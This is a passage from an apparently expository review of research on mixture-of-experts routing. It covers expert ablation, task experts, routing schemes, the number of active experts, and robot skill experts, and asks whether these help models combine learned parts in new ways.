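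Herbst and colleagues established what the experts contribute, but they did not test whether the model needs them by removing any. Ternovtsii and Bilak (2026), in *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts*, blocked individual experts in a small model with 8,192 very simple ones. They judged about 15 per cent of the experts to be clear specialists, such as one for "before", "after" and "prior", and about 65 per cent to be moderately mixed. Blocking one time expert lowered the probability of time words by 34 per cent, and blocking one place expert lowered the probability of place words by 23 per cent. Blocking a random expert had no effect, but this is a weak comparison because the model runs only about a dozen of each layer's 1,024 experts at a time, so a random one would almost always be idle.

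They also tried combining experts by pushing the router towards two at once:

| experts | effect of each alone | effect of each when combined |
|---|---|---|
| **time and number, different layers** | +567%, +19% | +513%, +18% |
| **time and place, same layer** | +567%, +44% | +41%, +35% |

The figures are changes in the probability of the matching words. Experts in different layers kept nearly their full effects, as reusable parts should. Ternovtsii and Bilak attribute the interference within a layer to their method, which disturbs all of that layer's routing. In both cases people chose the experts, so the test doesn't show that a router would find a useful new combination.

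### What the router responds to

A typical router computes each expert's score as a weighted sum of the numbers in the token's hidden state. Wang and colleagues proved that tokens with similar hidden states must therefore get similar scores, and confirmed this in five models. So experts specialize in regions of the hidden-state space, and their specialties match parts of the task only if the earlier layers have grouped the hidden states by those parts.

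A linear router could help with new combinations. Suppose a red triangle's hidden state is the sum of a "red" vector and a "triangle" vector. Each expert's score is then the sum of the contributions from "red" and "triangle". If "red" adds 2 to one expert's score, "triangle" adds 2 to another's, and neither affects any other score, a router that picks two experts will pick those two even if red triangles never appeared in training. If the hidden state depends on the pair in some other way, the router may pick different experts.

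In real models, routing patterns are hard to interpret. Wang and colleagues found that the first layer of one model used much the same experts for the word "apple" in everyday and programming contexts, but the experts differed more in later layers. The experts that a model used while processing a question did not predict those it used while generating the answer. In deep layers, unrelated texts sometimes activated almost identical experts.

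Nandakumar, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *A theoretical model for task routing in mixture-of-expert transformers*, studied when whole tasks should get their own experts. Each task consists of sentence templates and a table of facts, such as the template "… is spoken widely in …" and a table of languages and countries. They proved that one transformer layer can give each task its own expert. Attention separates the template from the subject, the router uses only the template to choose an expert, and the chosen expert retrieves the fact. The expert's size depends only on its own templates and facts.

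The proof shows that suitable weights exist, but training did not find them unaided. Nandakumar and colleagues trained small models on tasks drawn from a database of facts. Under ordinary training, with or without a load-balancing loss, each task's tokens spread over many experts. Clear task experts appeared only when an additional loss trained the router to send each task to a specified expert. All three kinds of training gave similar accuracy, so separating the tasks had little benefit. Clear task experts therefore seem to require both inputs that identify the task and some training pressure to separate tasks.

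The experiment may also have tested simple new combinations. Each task had five templates and 200 facts, and the test set was 20 per cent of the data. If Nandakumar and colleagues split the data by sentence, nearly every test sentence combined a fact and a template that had each appeared in training, but not together. Task experts improved accuracy on this test only slightly, if at all.

### Different routes, similar quality

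If a model's quality depended on finding the right experts, changing the routing should greatly affect that quality. *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (Ternovtsii and Bilak, 2026) compared routing schemes in models with about 80 million weights. Five of the schemes gave each expert a learned centre and sent each token to the experts whose centres were closest to it in direction.

| model | perplexity |
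|---|---|
| **five schemes with learned centres, 15 runs** | 33.9 to 34.7 |
| **random centres, never trained** | 35.0 |
| **fixed rule based on the token's position** | 36.0 |
| **standard router** | 32.8 |
| **monolithic, same computation per token** | 34.5 |
| **monolithic, same total weights** | 29.4 |

The five schemes were statistically equivalent within a margin of one point. The standard router did better, but it had over five times as many routing weights, and the gap shrank by two thirds when one of the other schemes was given the same number. Even arbitrary routing performed only one or two points worse. At least at this small scale, a model can therefore predict text fairly well with experts whose specialties don't match any real feature of the data.

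Some of these schemes also chained experts within a layer, choosing new ones after each update, much as a routing network does. Successive updates pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of 0.805 (1 means the same direction), so the chain mostly repeated one change instead of combining different ones. A single update with a learned multiplier worked as well. When Ternovtsii and Bilak changed the router so that the updates became almost perpendicular, perplexity stayed within the range of the other schemes.

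A better router can still bring a modest gain. Xiros, Damianos and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Magnitude*, note that all hidden states in a layer have much in common, which tells the router nothing about how tokens differ. Their contrastive router therefore compares each token *x* with a running average *x̄* of the layer's hidden states. The score of expert *e* is

(*Q*ₑ(*x*) − *Q*ₑ(*x̄*)) · *K*(*x*) / √*d*

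where *K* is a learned projection shared by all experts, *Q*ₑ is the expert's own projection, and *d* is the length of the projected vectors.

The resulting experts matched grammatical categories more closely. Xiros and colleagues scored how strongly each part of speech was concentrated in a few of the eight experts, from 0 if its words were spread evenly across all eight to 1 if they all went to one. A part of speech split evenly between two experts would score 0.67. Their router scored higher than a standard one on all 14 parts of speech, by 0.16 to 0.26 for function words such as prepositions and pronouns.

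Average accuracy on nine benchmarks was 0.67 to 1.77 points higher with this router than with three others. The gain over the standard router was 0.67 points with one active expert and 1.65 with two. One benchmark accounted for most of the first gain and about two fifths of the second. In a larger model, one of the other routers did slightly better. Replacing the running average with zero lowered accuracy and specialization, so the comparison with an average token does seem to help. But none of the benchmarks tested combinations known to be missing from training, so it is unclear whether a closer fit to grammar helps with those.

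### How many experts a new combination needs

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Mixture-of-Experts for Compositional Generalization*, trained transformers with eight experts per layer on symbolic puzzles, each of which combined several of eight possible rules. They withheld a quarter of the rule combinations from training. Models that ran one expert per token always did worst on the withheld combinations. Running two was enough for easy puzzles, but for puzzles with four or more rules, the best number of active experts rose roughly with the number of rules.

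This fits the idea that each rule needs its own expert, but a simpler explanation is that running more experts means more computation per token. Accuracy on the ordinary test set followed a similar pattern, so the benefit was not specific to new combinations. Zhao and colleagues also don't compare their models with a monolithic one. Their theory predicts that harder tasks need more active experts, but it already assumes that one part of the error shrinks in proportion to the number of active experts.

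They also changed the number of active experts in two trained language models and had them write short texts showing several language skills at once. Mixtral normally runs two experts per token. With two, it got perfect scores when the text had to show one or two skills and zero when it had to show four. With four experts, it showed about 75 per cent of the four skills. But the scores were erratic. One active expert did better than two on the four-skill task, and three did much worse than two on the easiest task. Also, nobody knows which combinations of skills Mixtral's training text contained.

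In *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks*, Nakamura, Ishikawa and colleagues (2025) varied the number of experts separately from the amount of computation. They trained models with 8 to 256 experts per layer, with 2 to 16 running at a time. As the number of experts grew, the models kept improving at recalling facts. On school mathematics problems, they improved up to a point and then got worse, even though they kept getting better at predicting their training text. Neither further training with rewards nor extra computation at answering time removed this difference.

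More computation per token helped with mathematics, but when computation was held fixed, the number of active experts made almost no difference. This supports the simpler explanation of the puzzle results. Mathematical reasoning was also best at about 20 training tokens per weight, so adding experts without adding data can make it worse. Nakamura and colleagues did not withhold any combinations from training, but their results suggest that extra experts mainly store facts rather than provide steps that a model can recombine.

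### Skills for a robot

An expert that handles one token in one layer may be too small to correspond to a skill. Shah, Jhaveri and colleagues (2026) used larger units in *Emergent Compositional Skills in Mixture-of-Experts VLAs*. Their system controls a robot arm from camera images and a written instruction. It has 16 experts, each a small set of changes to a shared network. The router chooses once per forward pass and applies that choice in every layer, so an expert controls a short stretch of movement and a task becomes a sequence of experts, as in the routing network of 2018.

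Some experts specialized in recognizable skills, although training used no skill labels. One carried a held object to its destination, whether a stove or a microwave. Another released an object and drew back, and a third grasped things with thin handles. Some experts were used mainly for one task, and six of the 16 were largely unused. The system performed about as well as the same network without experts.

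Shah and colleagues then overrode the router in one task to make the robot use the grasping expert. The robot grasped a mug, while another expert in the same situation moved the arm away. They report that the router never chose the grasping expert in this task, but elsewhere they describe it doing so, which makes it unclear how new the combination was. In another case, the robot missed an object, and choosing the grasping expert again let it recover.

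The learned router did not generalize to new combinations, and choosing experts by hand worked better for combining skills. Shah and colleagues give examples of this but no success rates, and they acknowledge that experts sometimes do things unrelated to their usual skill. Still, in these examples the experts could do more than the router used them for.
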